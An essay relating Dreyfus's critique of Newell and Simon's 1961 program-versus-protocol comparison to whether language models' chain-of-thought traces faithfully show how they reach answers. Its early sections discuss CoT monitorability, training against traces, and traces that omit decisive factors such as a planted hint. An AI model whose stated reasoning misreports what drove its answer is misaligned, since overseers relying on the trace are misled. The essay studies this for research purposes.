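# Dreyfus's critique of cognitive simulation and the question whether a model's reasoning trace shows how it reached its answer

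## What a reasoning trace is, and the 1960s dispute it resembles

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. The strongest current models routinely write one, often at great length, and it usually looks like the notes of someone working through a problem. Researchers disagree about whether it shows how the model reached its answer. A similar dispute arose in the 1960s, when two founders of artificial intelligence and a philosopher argued over whether the steps of a computer program could show how a person had solved a problem.

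*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a trace. The problem is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace starts from the fact that a perimeter is the sum of the sides. The hypotenuse is missing, so the next step applies Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13). The last step adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. Every line is correct. But the 5-12-13 triangle may have appeared so often in the network's training data that "30" was available before the network wrote a word, and the trace could still look exactly the same.

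### How a model writes, and how developers train it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The trace and the answer both come out of this loop. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write it compactly. For a question *x*, the model *M* first samples a trace *c*, and then an answer *y* given both:

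$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The trace can affect the answer because *c* is on the right-hand side. When the network produces the answer, its input includes the trace it has already written. The input also includes the question *x*, so the answer can depend on the question alone.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation of why writing helps a model. Each run of the network sends the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out, however hard the problem is. A search that has to try something, look at the result and decide whether to go on will eventually reach that limit. Writing gets around it because the network can put a partial result into the text and build on it in the next run. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about an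 idealized version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. If it may write *t(n)* tokens on an input of length *n*, it can carry out anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in *t(n)* steps.

So there is good reason to expect that the model uses its trace somehow for problems above the ceiling, but no such reason for a 5-12-13 triangle. The theorem is also only about capacity, and it does not require the written steps to do for the network what they do for an English reader. The ceiling also varies with the model. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models and some architecture changes let models reason more successfully without writing anything down.

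Training comes in stages. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human text, and this is where it picks up what a worked solution looks like. Reinforcement learning comes later: the model attempts problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually plain version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a model called R1-Zero, the instructions asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags properly. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training rule compared the reward *r* of each attempt with the rest of the group:

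$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive *A* and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer earns one point, and all 16 use the tags correctly, then each right attempt gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *A* applies to the attempt as a whole, so a right answer gets the same 1.7 whether it follows a sound derivation, two errors that cancel out, or a page of irrelevant algebra.

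This worked very well for getting right answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. Its traces also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and became conversational. One trace breaks off partway through an equation with nested square roots: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The reward gives no particular reason to read this as the report of an insight, though it may be one. Training would have favored the phrase if starting over tended to lead to right answers, whatever was going on in the network at the time.

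Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, make the general point that training of this kind favors traces that help produce correct answers but does not require them to be valid derivations, let alone records of how the model reached its answers. They find the same emphasis on outcomes in the published recipe for another Chinese model, Kimi K1.5. Methods that grade individual steps exist, but neither recipe uses them.

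Developers sometimes depart from the rule of thumb that the trace should get no direct reward. DeepSeek did so when it turned R1-Zero into the more readable R1. It began R1's training with thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, added a reward for the share of the trace's words that were in the intended language, and scored the trace as well as the answer for harmlessness. R1's traces sound like a person thinking partly because DeepSeek wanted them to. Developers also break the rule by accident, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for doing so more than once. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) deliberately reward the trace for carrying information about the model's output. In their tests, this made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace.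 But a trace can be informative about an output and still be wrong about how the model produced it, and none of these deliberate rewards compares the trace with what the network did.

### Three questions inside the word "faithful"

Researchers usually ask whether a trace is *faithful*, but that word covers at least three different questions. Some of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

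- Causal use: does the answer depend on the content of the trace?
- Completeness: does the trace mention the factors that decided the answer?
- Process match: are the steps in the trace the steps that the network carried out?

Suppose the user in the triangle example adds, "my textbook gives 32 cm," and the model writes that the hypotenuse is 15 cm by Pythagoras's theorem, adds 5 + 12 + 15 and answers 32 cm. An experimenter changes the 15 in the trace to 13 and lets the model finish, and it answers 30 cm. The trace passes on causal use but fails on completeness, because the model would have written 13 without the user's remark, and the trace never mentions the textbook. If someone could look inside the network and found that it had got the 15 by subtracting the two legs from 32, the trace would also fail on process match, because the theorem played no part in producing the number.

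The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose there is no textbook, and the network forms the 169, takes the root and arrives at 30 within the single run that reads the question, then writes out those same steps. The trace matches the process and leaves out nothing important, but the answer does not depend on it and would still be 30 if the trace were deleted.

Published definitions lean toward different members of this trio. Zaman and Srivastava quote a process-match definition by Jacovi and Goldberg from 2020, on which an explanation is faithful if it aligns with the model's true reasoning process. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also defines faithfulness as process match, between two processes: the movement of information through the network's internal states and its gradual expression in the text. Barez and colleagues list four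 criteria. Two of them, causal relevance and causal dependence, belong under causal use, and a third is completeness. The fourth is soundness, meaning that the reasoning is correct by the standards of its field. They say that soundness is not strictly required, since a trace can be an accurate record of bad reasoning, but this is hard to reconcile with their counting it among criteria that are jointly necessary. Nwadike and colleagues treat soundness separately and call it validity, which seems better, because whether an argument is good is a separate question from whether the network used it.

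The most active argument is about completeness. One common test plants a hint in the question, checks that the hint changed the answer, and labels the trace unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over many parts working in parallel, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. A hint that the trace never mentions may still affect the answer through the trace, as the textbook does in the invented case. Zaman and Srivastava's title is a response to that of a paper by Barez and colleagues, who in fact agree that a faithful trace need not put every internal computation into words and ask for the *critical* causal factors. The two sides still disagree about which omissions count, and that probably depends on what the reader wants the trace for. Someone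 checking for bias needs to know about the textbook, while someone looking for the arithmetic slip may not. Conversely, *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that evidence that a model uses its trace doesn't guarantee that the trace contains everything relevant.

### Newell, Simon and Dreyfus

Process match is an old question, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first asked a version of it about people. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Two years later they introduced the General Problem Solver, which used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, looked for an operation to reduce it, and repeated the process. Newell and Simon's project,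 cognitive simulation, was to explain human thinking by writing programs that go through the same steps. Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about programs. In 1961 Newell and Simon compared the General Problem Solver's steps with what a student said while solving the same problem, and took the partial match as encouraging evidence.

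The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was not persuaded by the 1961 comparison. In August 1964 he gave an informal talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. He developed the talk into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND issued in December 1965 with a note that the views were his own, and then into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Much of both texts is about tasks that the programs of the day did badly, such as chess and translation, and later machines have made much of that criticism outdated. Dreyfus also argued that the match found in 1961 could not show that people think in program-like steps, because Newell and Simon had assumed this in order to interpret the evidence as they did. This objection does not depend on the programs' failures. He called the belief that people think in such steps the associationist assumption in 1965 and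 the psychological assumption in 1972.

The 1972 book also quotes a distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that is useful for reasoning traces. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also do so by the same type of process. Dreyfus gives an example that illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. A slide rule and a digital computer can both produce a square root, but nobody thinks the slide rule goes through the computer's steps. He thought weak equivalence was not enough for psychology, because a psychological theory has to explain how the mind works as well as predict its outputs. By "type" of process he meant only things that people at least sometimes do consciously, such as searching or sorting, which excluded brain chemistry.

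Fodor's definition does not specify how finely to sort processes into types. Suppose one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the long multiplication taught in schools. They are of the same type to somebody who cares only that both work through digits in order, but of different types to somebody who counts the steps. The same ambiguity applies to reasoning traces. A reader who follows the triangle trace line by line gets 30 cm, as the network did, so the written procedure and the network are weakly equivalent on this question. The matching answers cannot show whether they are strongly equivalent, which would require that the network also squared the legs, added the squares and took the root. Somebody would have to define what those steps mean for a network.

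The word "trace" means different things in the two disputes. When Dreyfus discusses the 1961 comparison, a "machine trace" is the record of the steps a program carried out, and the "protocol" is the verbatim record of what the student said. A language model's reasoning trace consists of the system's own words, so its 1961 counterpart is the student's protocol. It is therefore clearer to call the older machine record a *program trace*. Nobody had to ask whether the program trace was faithful, since the General Problem Solver generated it by running.

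The closest equivalent of a program trace for a language model would be a record of its activations, the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it produces each token. Anyone with a copy of the model can log all of them. But activations have no labels, unlike the General Problem Solver's trace, which used terms Newell and Simon had chosen, such as goals, differences and operations. Someone has to work out which activations, if any, amount to taking a square root.

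## The 1961 comparison of a program with one student's spoken reasoning

The Logic Theorist proved theorems that people also prove, but it could have used a different process. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) replied to this objection that nobody had specified another mechanism that could do the job, apart from exhaustive searches that would need hundreds or thousands of years for proofs the program found in minutes. That was a fair point about the alternatives in 1958, but it didn't show how people prove theorems. They also conceded that they had written the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data. Simon and Newell later set a stricter standard in *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the work up to 1970. They called a program's ability to solve the problems only a first step, and wrote that a program explains human problem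 solving only to the extent that it uses the processes people use.

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver to try to meet that standard. They reported in Computers and Automation (1959) that they had asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and had built the program to describe those students' behavior as closely as possible. They regarded thinking aloud as behavior, like circling an answer on a test, and distinguished it from introspection, in which a person offers a theory of their own mind. They left it as a separate question what an investigator may infer from the talk about the processes behind it.

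### The student's problem

Newell and Simon (1961), in *GPS*, took up that question for the opening minutes of a single session. An engineering student had to turn the expression on the left into the one on the right:

$$(R \supset \sim P)\cdot(\sim R \supset Q) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sim(\sim Q \cdot P)$$

In logic ⊃ means "if … then", ∼ means "not", · means "and", and ∨, used below, means "or". The first expression therefore means "if R then not P, and if not R then Q". Since R is either true or false, P cannot be true unless Q is, which is what the second expression means. But the student could treat the task as a puzzle about rearranging shapes, and mostly did, calling ⊃ the horseshoe and ∼ the tilde. He had a sheet of twelve rules. When he named a rule and an expression, the experimenter wrote the result on the board. Five of the rules matter here.

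| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | A ⊃ B becomes ∼B ⊃ ∼A |
| 6 | A ⊃ B becomes ∼A ∨ B, and the reverse |
| 7 | (A ∨ B)·(A ∨ C) becomes A ∨ (B·C), and the reverse |
| 8 | A·B becomes A alone, or B alone |
| 12 | A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C together give A ⊃ C |

### Means-ends analysis

The program uses a method familiar from ordinary life. It looks for a means of reducing the difference between the present state and the desired one, and treats each obstacle to using that means as a new problem to solve. In the example that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave in Computers and Automation, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the people there that he or she needs one, and can do that by telephone.

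The program does this with three types of goal, each of which can create goals of the other types.

- Transform one expression into another: compare the two, pick out a difference, set the goal of reducing it, and then compare again.
- Reduce a difference: look up a rule that affects differences of that sort, and set the goal of applying it.
- Apply a rule: check whether the expression has the form that the rule requires. If not, set a goal of changing it until it does.

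The program looks up rules in a table that links each kind of difference to the rules that affect it. The table lists rule 8 under surplus letters, because it removes half of an expression. It lists rule 6 under both connectives and signs, because that rule exchanges ⊃ for ∨ and adds or removes a tilde. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the table themselves, though they thought it would be easy to have the program derive it by comparing the two sides of each rule.

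The differences also have an order of difficulty. In the 1959 version, a missing letter is the hardest, followed by a surplus letter, a letter that occurs the wrong number of times, a wrong sign, a wrong connective, a wrong grouping and a wrong position. If a subgoal is harder by this order than the goal it serves, the program rejects it and goes back to look for another way. Without some such check, repairing a small difference could lead to larger and larger ones.

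### The program trace beside the protocol

The program numbered its goals as it set them. The table shows the first 19 goals beside the student's remarks on the same part of the problem.

| Goals | Program trace | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Transform the starting expression into the target; delete R; apply rule 8 | The student wants to eliminate one of the sides with rule 8 |
| 4–8 | The left half alone lacks Q: reject. The right half alone lacks P: reject | He can't do that, because he would lose either the Q or the P |
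| 9–14 | Apply rule 7. It needs ∨ in both halves, so apply rule 6 to the left half and then to the right | He looks for a way to get rid of the horseshoes, asks for rule 6 on both sides, and plans to try rule 7 next |
| 15–17 | Apply rule 7. The two Rs differ in sign, so apply rule 6 to the right half again | He can almost apply rule 7, but one R needs a tilde. He should have used rule 6 on the left side only |
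| 18–19 | Apply rule 7. The ⊃ in the right half is in the way: reject | He tries rule 7 and finds that the horseshoe prevents it |

In the first two rows, the program sets the goal of deleting R because the target contains no R, and the table of connections leads it to rule 8. Keeping only the left half leaves R ⊃ ∼P, which has no Q. Adding a missing letter is harder than deleting a surplus one, so the program rejects the subgoal of adding Q. It then tries the right half, which has no P, and rejects the new subgoal for the same reason. The student proposes rule 8, notices that it would remove a letter he needs, and drops it. Newell and Simon thought he could hardly have expressed the program's reasoning more clearly, and that his remark would be hard to explain without some such mechanism.

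The student and the program both then try rule 7, which would merge the two halves and leave one R instead of two. To apply it, each half must contain ∨ and begin with ∼R. Rule 6 supplies the ∨ on the right but turns ∼R into R. Reversing rule 6 restores ∼R but also brings back the ⊃. The right half therefore cannot meet both requirements at once. The student and the program run into this problem within a few steps of each other.

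Rule 8 would have worked, because the student could use it twice on the original line and keep both halves. Rule 2 then turns R ⊃ ∼P into P ⊃ ∼R, rule 12 combines this with ∼R ⊃ Q to give P ⊃ Q, and a few small changes turn that into the target. So the student and the program rejected a promising move for the same bad reason and tried the same approach, which led nowhere.

This makes the match more interesting than agreement on correct steps would have been. Simon and Newell later pointed out that the more adaptive a system is, the more its behavior reflects the demands of the task and the less it reflects the system itself. Their example was the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. Solvers fill in the letters in nearly the same order, largely because the arithmetic settles some columns before others. Two quite different solvers could therefore agree on the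 order, but they are less likely to make the same avoidable mistake unless the investigators built the program with such mistakes in mind. The designers of the General Problem Solver had studied students working on just such problems, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

### A one-sided test and five exceptions

Newell and Simon called their test of fit "one-sided but exacting". Every remark the student makes about the task must have a counterpart in the program trace. A step in the trace need not have a counterpart in the protocol, because the investigator may suppose that the student took it silently.

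Simon and Newell gave a decent reason for the asymmetry in their April 1961 article in Computers and Automation. They explained that the theory does not claim that problem solving is conscious, and that many of its steps never reach awareness, so a student would be unlikely to voice every step. The theory claims only that the student's observable behavior, his moves and his words, will be substantially the same as the program's.

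The asymmetry also makes the test easier to pass than it sounds. A program that considered all twelve rules at every turn would have a counterpart for any rule the student might name. It would do badly on order and purpose, though, because the student mentions rule 6 after giving up rule 8, and in order to use rule 7. Much of the test's strength therefore comes from the order of the student's remarks and the reasons he gives in them. But to use those reasons as evidence, the investigator has to more or less accept them as true. That is a stronger assumption than treating his speech as behavior, and later experiments on human reports cast some doubt on it.

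Even by this one-sided standard the fit was imperfect, and Newell and Simon listed five exceptions.

The program does not distinguish between internal and external actions. The student tried rule 8 only in his head, but he asked the experimenter to write out the result of rule 6. In the program's trace, both steps are applications of a rule that produce a new expression. The theory therefore does not explain when a person will have a step written on the board, even though the board is one of the few things an observer can see.

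The program also lacks a proper model of searching the rule sheet. At one point the student looks for a way to remove the horseshoes, doesn't see one, and then finds rule 6. Later he scans the rules for a way to change the sign of R and finds nothing he can use. The program gets the relevant rules for each difference from its table of connections rather than by scanning a sheet, so it cannot overlook a rule and then spot it a moment later.

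The student also handled some things together that the program took one at a time. He dismissed both forms of rule 8 in a single remark and asked for both uses of rule 6 in a single request. Newell and Simon thought that a program that considered the two forms of rule 8 together would fit better. They also allowed that the student might have considered them separately, as the program did, and reported the results together. Assuming such an unreported step makes the existing program too easy to defend, because the student's remark fits both a program that considers the two forms in sequence and one that considers them together.

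Early on, the student remarked that the expression looked "too complicated" to work with. Nothing in the program corresponds to this remark, because it compares expressions with a target and has no general measure of complexity. By the time of their review, Simon and Newell had often heard the same complaint from subjects working on proofs, and they interpreted it as a judgment that the current position was unpromising to continue from. Their newer theory allowed for such judgments. The General Problem Solver's method of finding and reducing differences, which had been central for a decade, became a special case of a more general account of how people pick up information to guide a search.

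Newell and Simon called the student's correction of an earlier step a serious exception. His expression had ∨ in both halves and the wrong sign on one R. He said that he "should have used rule 6" on the left-hand side only, and asked the experimenter to do that instead. The program also arrived at rule 6, but it applied the rule in reverse to the expression it had just produced. Both ended up with (∼R ∨ ∼P)·(∼R ⊃ Q). The student got there by revising an earlier decision, while the program had no way to treat a past step as a mistake. An observer who saw only the resulting lines would miss this difference.

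In Fodor's terms, the program and the student are weakly equivalent at this point, but they are not strongly equivalent if revising a decision is a different type of process from applying a rule backward. The student's sentence is the only evidence of this difference, which is a good reason to collect protocols. It also shows that the program could fail the one-sided test. Dreyfus later treated mismatches like this one as evidence against the theory itself, while Newell and Simon took them to mean that the program needed more work.

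### How much one protocol can show

Newell and Simon warned that their program had many degrees of freedom and that they had little data to constrain it. They could choose which differences the program recognized, how to rank them, which rules to list for each, and in what order to try those rules. Changing any of these would change the program's trace. The list of differences had already changed since 1959. Such revision was part of the research strategy Simon and Newell describe, in which the investigator compares the program with human subjects and then modifies it to bring the two closer together. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but a protocol that has helped shape the program cannot also serve as an independent test of it. A harder test would be to leave the program unchanged and see whether it predicted the student's remarks on his next problem.

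Their conclusion was much bolder than the warning. They wrote that a complex but "finite and determinate set of laws" could account for the free behavior of a reasonably intelligent person, though they granted that they knew this only for small fragments. The program does support part of this. It is a finite set of rules that, when run, produced a sequence of steps matching much of what the student said. That was worth demonstrating at a time when, as Simon and Newell recalled, many people regarded problem solving as almost magical. That the same or similar rules also governed the student is a separate claim. It rests on how closely the program's steps fit the student's words, which the degrees of freedom make hard to judge.

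The fit also depended on who judged it, and in 1961 the people who decided that "I can't do that" corresponded to a rejected subgoal had also written the program. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) still described protocol analysis as an informal art in which each investigator used the material to suit their own needs. They hoped that a program with fixed rules would make the analysis more objective and state explicitly what in a protocol counted for or against a theory. The first version of their program handled only puzzles that substitute numbers for letters.

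Newell and colleagues said in 1958 that a program, taken as a theory, describes one individual in one class of situations, and that the investigator must modify it when either changes. They expected the programs for different people to resemble one another, since otherwise there could be no general theory of problem solving. Ohlsson, who had used the method himself, found in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) that this hope had mostly failed. In a puzzle about the order of colored blocks in a stack, some of his subjects pictured the whole stack and read off the answer, while others used the clues piecemeal to eliminate answers. Those two strategies cannot be averaged, and nobody found another good way to combine such cases into a general result. A single protocol could also take 10 to 30 hours to analyze. Ohlsson thought the main achievement was to prove that such an analysis was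 possible at all, and that fitting programs to the moves of individual people meant overfitting to largely meaningless variations.

That criticism seems right about general laws but a little too hard on the single case. One sentence about rule 6 was enough to reveal something the student did that the program could not. A case like this can refute a detailed hypothesis about how one person solved one problem and show that a kind of explanation is workable, but it can't show how common the process is or rule out other programs that would fit as well.

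Another puzzle illustrates the risk of going further. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In Computers and Automation, Simon and Newell reported that the General Problem Solver could solve it after some reorganization, with no new types of goal or method, and they counted this as evidence that the theory was general. Ohlsson recounts that in 1974 the psychologist James Greeno compared the program with people working on the puzzle and found that it explained their behavior poorly. The people built their solutions from short runs of forward moves, without the program's stack of subgoals.

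## Dreyfus's argument against that comparison, and the replies

Greeno compared the General Problem Solver with new participants working on a different puzzle. Nine years earlier, Dreyfus had raised a more basic objection, questioning how much Newell and Simon could learn from this kind of comparison. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT when his students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, which hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Newell and Simon vigorously criticized the paper he wrote, and RAND issued it over their objections.

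### The argument in outline

The argument appears in the 1965 paper and again, partly word for word, in the fourth chapter of the 1972 book. It has six premises.

1. A program and a person can get similar results by different processes, so only a detailed comparison of their steps can show that the processes are alike.
2. The evidence comes only from tasks that people can to some extent put into words, such as logic problems and games.
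3. Newell and Simon adjusted the program to fit the protocol.
4. The fit was still incomplete, and they listed the exceptions without explaining them.
5. Where the program trace had steps that the protocol lacked, they assumed that the student had taken those steps without reporting them, and that the unreported steps were of the same kind as the reported ones.
6. Their only ground for that assumption was the hypothesis that people think in program-like steps, which was the hypothesis they were supposed to be testing.

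Dreyfus concluded that the hypothesis "produces the evidence by which it is later confirmed". He thought this had happened gradually. In their early work, Newell and Simon only *postulated* that a program made up of elementary processes governs a person's behavior. Dreyfus didn't object to their postulating this, because scientists may start from the simplest hypothesis available and, while trying it out, suppose that a person takes steps without mentioning them. But they must eventually drop the hypothesis if later work doesn't support it.

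Newell and Simon later wrote of a "growing body of evidence" that the brain's elementary processes are very similar to some of those in a computer's instruction codes. Dreyfus asked what this evidence was, since nobody had filled the gaps in the protocols or explained the exceptions. As far as he could see, it consisted of the programs themselves, which looked like successes only to someone who already expected further work to remove their gaps and exceptions. He compared this to backing a person's credit with a loan secured by that same credit.

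### The undefended rook

The 1965 paper uses a chess player's protocol to show what might happen in a step the player doesn't report. Simon believed that chess masters use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to keep their search manageable, and that investigators could discover these heuristics by recording what the players say. In one protocol he had quoted, the player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". The player then considers pushing a pawn. If the bishop retreats, the queen can give check and take the rook.

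Dreyfus called the second part *counting out*, or going through the possibilities one at a time, as the chess programs of the day did. But the player first had to notice the rook, which Dreyfus called *zeroing in*, and the protocol contains no steps for that. He explained it using William James's idea of the fringes of consciousness, where things we are barely aware of affect how the thing we are attending to looks. To somebody who knows a house, the front looks thicker than a facade because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, cues from all over the board might make one corner look weak without the player considering each cue separately.

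A defender of cognitive simulation could reply that the noticing was also counting out, only fast and unconscious. Dreyfus answered with a dilemma. If the unconscious counting is fast and accurate, there is no reason for it to stop at the rook. It could continue until the best move came to mind, and the slow, awkward conscious counting would be unnecessary. If the unconscious counting is not good enough for that, it is hard to see what the player gains by switching to a conscious version of the same process.

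The dilemma can be escaped, because a quick unconscious check could be reliable for finding undefended pieces but useless for working out combinations. To find an undefended piece, a player has to check whether each of the opponent's pieces, at most 16, is protected by another, and nothing on the board moves during the check. Working out a combination means holding imagined positions in mind while the possibilities multiply with every move. Dreyfus dismissed a piece-by-piece check as impossible, citing an estimate by Newell, Shaw and Simon that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions in analyzing a move. But the estimate is about positions, and a check of all 16 pieces takes place within a single position.

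Dreyfus had harder cases, such as the player who feels that "he looks weak over here". This case is harder because nobody has a short list of things to check for weakness. Even there, the protocol records only that the player noticed something, which fits both an unconscious search and the fringes of consciousness. So it gives Simon no evidence that the noticing was a search, which is all that Dreyfus's argument about evidence requires. But Dreyfus also claimed that there was good reason to doubt that it was a search, and the dilemma is too weak to establish that.

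His critics mostly attacked this further claim. A reviewer of the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that "zeroing in" could mean two things. It could mean the ability to arrange the facts of a problem so that a solution becomes clear, but that is hardly different from the ability to solve the problem efficiently, and Dreyfus had not shown that machines can't have it. Or it could mean the experience of the facts seeming to rearrange themselves. A machine may never have that experience, but the reviewer saw little reason to think it would need to.

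Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, wrote a long and often insulting reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that we can learn little about the mechanisms of our brains from introspection. For example, a clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina is a mosaic of separate receptors. He also mentioned studies of how people recognize faces, though he admitted that he did not know this research well. People feel that they respond to the whole face, but their mistakes suggest that many of them rely mainly on a few features.

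This is a good objection to treating the feeling of zeroing in as evidence of a process without steps, but it also applies to Newell and Simon. If a smooth impression can come from separate parts, then an orderly report of steps can come from a process that has no such steps. This was not a problem for Papert, because he was mainly defending people who wanted to build intelligent machines, and they do not need protocols to be accurate, but Newell and Simon needed the student's stated reasons to be roughly true.

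### Equations and the processes they describe

Dreyfus suspected that much of the confidence in cognitive simulation came from an argument that does not depend on protocols. He accepted its premises that the brain is a physical object, that equations can describe physical processes, and that a digital computer with enough time and memory can solve those equations. He did not accept its conclusion that the brain must itself be working through discrete steps.

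Dreyfus imagined an ion solution that reproduces the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the short lines attached to their ends. The solution does this by settling into chemical equilibrium, which takes moments. A computer could simulate it by breaking the equations that describe it into small pieces and solving those, though this might take centuries. It would be silly to infer that the solution is an ultrafast computer, or that it uses a clever heuristic to shorten the calculation. The computer would not even be handling the same information, since its numbers would stand for the solution's chemical properties, whereas the solution responds to the lines.

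In 1972 he used the same point against Fodor. A surface's texture looks finer with distance, and people use this change to judge depth. A psychologist would calculate the rate of change in a series of operations, and Fodor concluded that the nervous system must also perform a series of elementary operations. Dreyfus replied that an analog device, which works with continuous quantities, could very well do this without such operations, just as planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations.

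This seems right. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who disliked most of the book, had no objection to the distinction between a theory's form and the form of what it describes. But the distinction only stops us from inferring one from the other. The equations of physics also describe a mechanical adding machine, which does work in steps. The brain might resemble the adding machine in some tasks and the ion solution in others, and we can't determine which from the equations or from a successful simulation.

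### How well the premises hold up

Both sides accepted that similar results do not establish a similar process. Newell and Simon had adopted the stricter standard, which is why they collected protocols. Papert relied on the same distinction when he praised Arthur Samuel's checkers program. He thought its great scientific value was in showing that a very simple procedure can sometimes get the same results as human intuition, and he stressed that it was not meant to imitate human thinking beyond winning the game. Dreyfus wrote that the failure so far to find detailed similarities did not by itself justify rejecting the hypothesis.

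The theory does cover only tasks that people can talk through, but this limits its scope more than it weakens the theory within that scope. A good account of how people solve logic problems would be worth having even if it didn't explain how they recognize faces. The restriction matters more when somebody generalizes from these tasks to all thinking. People also speak one word at a time, so a spoken record will tend to look like a sequence of steps whatever produced it. Dreyfus noted that the closest match between protocol and program came from EPAM, a program by Edward Feigenbaum that simulated how people memorize pairs of nonsense syllables. He called this a dubious triumph, since the task requires no understanding.

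Dreyfus's complaint about adjusting the program is fair as an objection to how a theory is tested, but not to how it is built, since nearly every theory starts by accommodating some known facts.

The demand for a perfect fit is the weakest part of the argument. In both texts Dreyfus wrote that scientific laws allow no exceptions, and imagined Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. But feathers fall more slowly than Galileo's law implies, and physicists keep the law because air resistance explains the difference. By 1972 Dreyfus had allowed for such cases. He wrote that a theorist may bring an exception under the theory, suggest where to look for an explanation, or show why the theory would lead us to expect such difficulties, but he said that Newell and Simon had done none of these.

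But his own 1965 paper quotes them suggesting where to look. They thought the student's correction of his earlier use of rule 6 might call for giving the program "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus had dismissed this as an epicycle, like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to rescue their theory of the planets. He argued that the student's decision to go back must have come from a very selective check, because a program that rechecked every past step at every stage would be hopelessly slow.

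A program could avoid rechecking everything by recording which use of which rule had last changed each part of the expression. When R turned out to have the wrong sign, the program could go straight to the use of rule 6 on the right-hand side. Papert thought Dreyfus made this kind of mistake throughout his work. Dreyfus would think of the most obvious procedure, see that it was too slow, and conclude that no procedure could do the job. Papert compared this to assuming that a machine must read the entire telephone directory to find one number, when the names are in alphabetical order. This doesn't show that the student kept such a record, only that his correction is compatible with a program-like explanation, which would need evidence of its own.

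Dreyfus also anticipated the reply that every theory has anomalies, using an example from Thomas Kuhn's study of scientific revolutions. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth, was only half of what astronomers observed, yet physicists did not abandon Newton's theory. Dreyfus replied that Newton's theory already worked elsewhere, while Newell and Simon's did not work perfectly even in a case they had chosen. He added that Europe's best mathematical physicists kept trying to explain the discrepancy in the moon's motion, while nobody in cognitive simulation seemed interested in the exceptions.

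The first difference is a good reason to trust Newton more than Newell and Simon, but it does not make a partial account worthless. The second is at least overstated. Simon and Newell's later theory accommodated one of the five exceptions, the remark that an expression looked "too complicated". The change came years afterward, but it is the kind of repair that Dreyfus said nobody was attempting.

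He also chose his quotations unevenly. In 1961 Newell and Simon said their evidence was fragmentary, and called the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Dreyfus quoted this early in the 1965 paper and described the conclusion as rather cautious. But when he criticized their method, in both texts, he omitted that passage and quoted the much bolder sentence about a finite and determinate set of laws. He was right to object to the bolder sentence, which goes well beyond the evidence, but a theory can be a good first approximation despite five exceptions.

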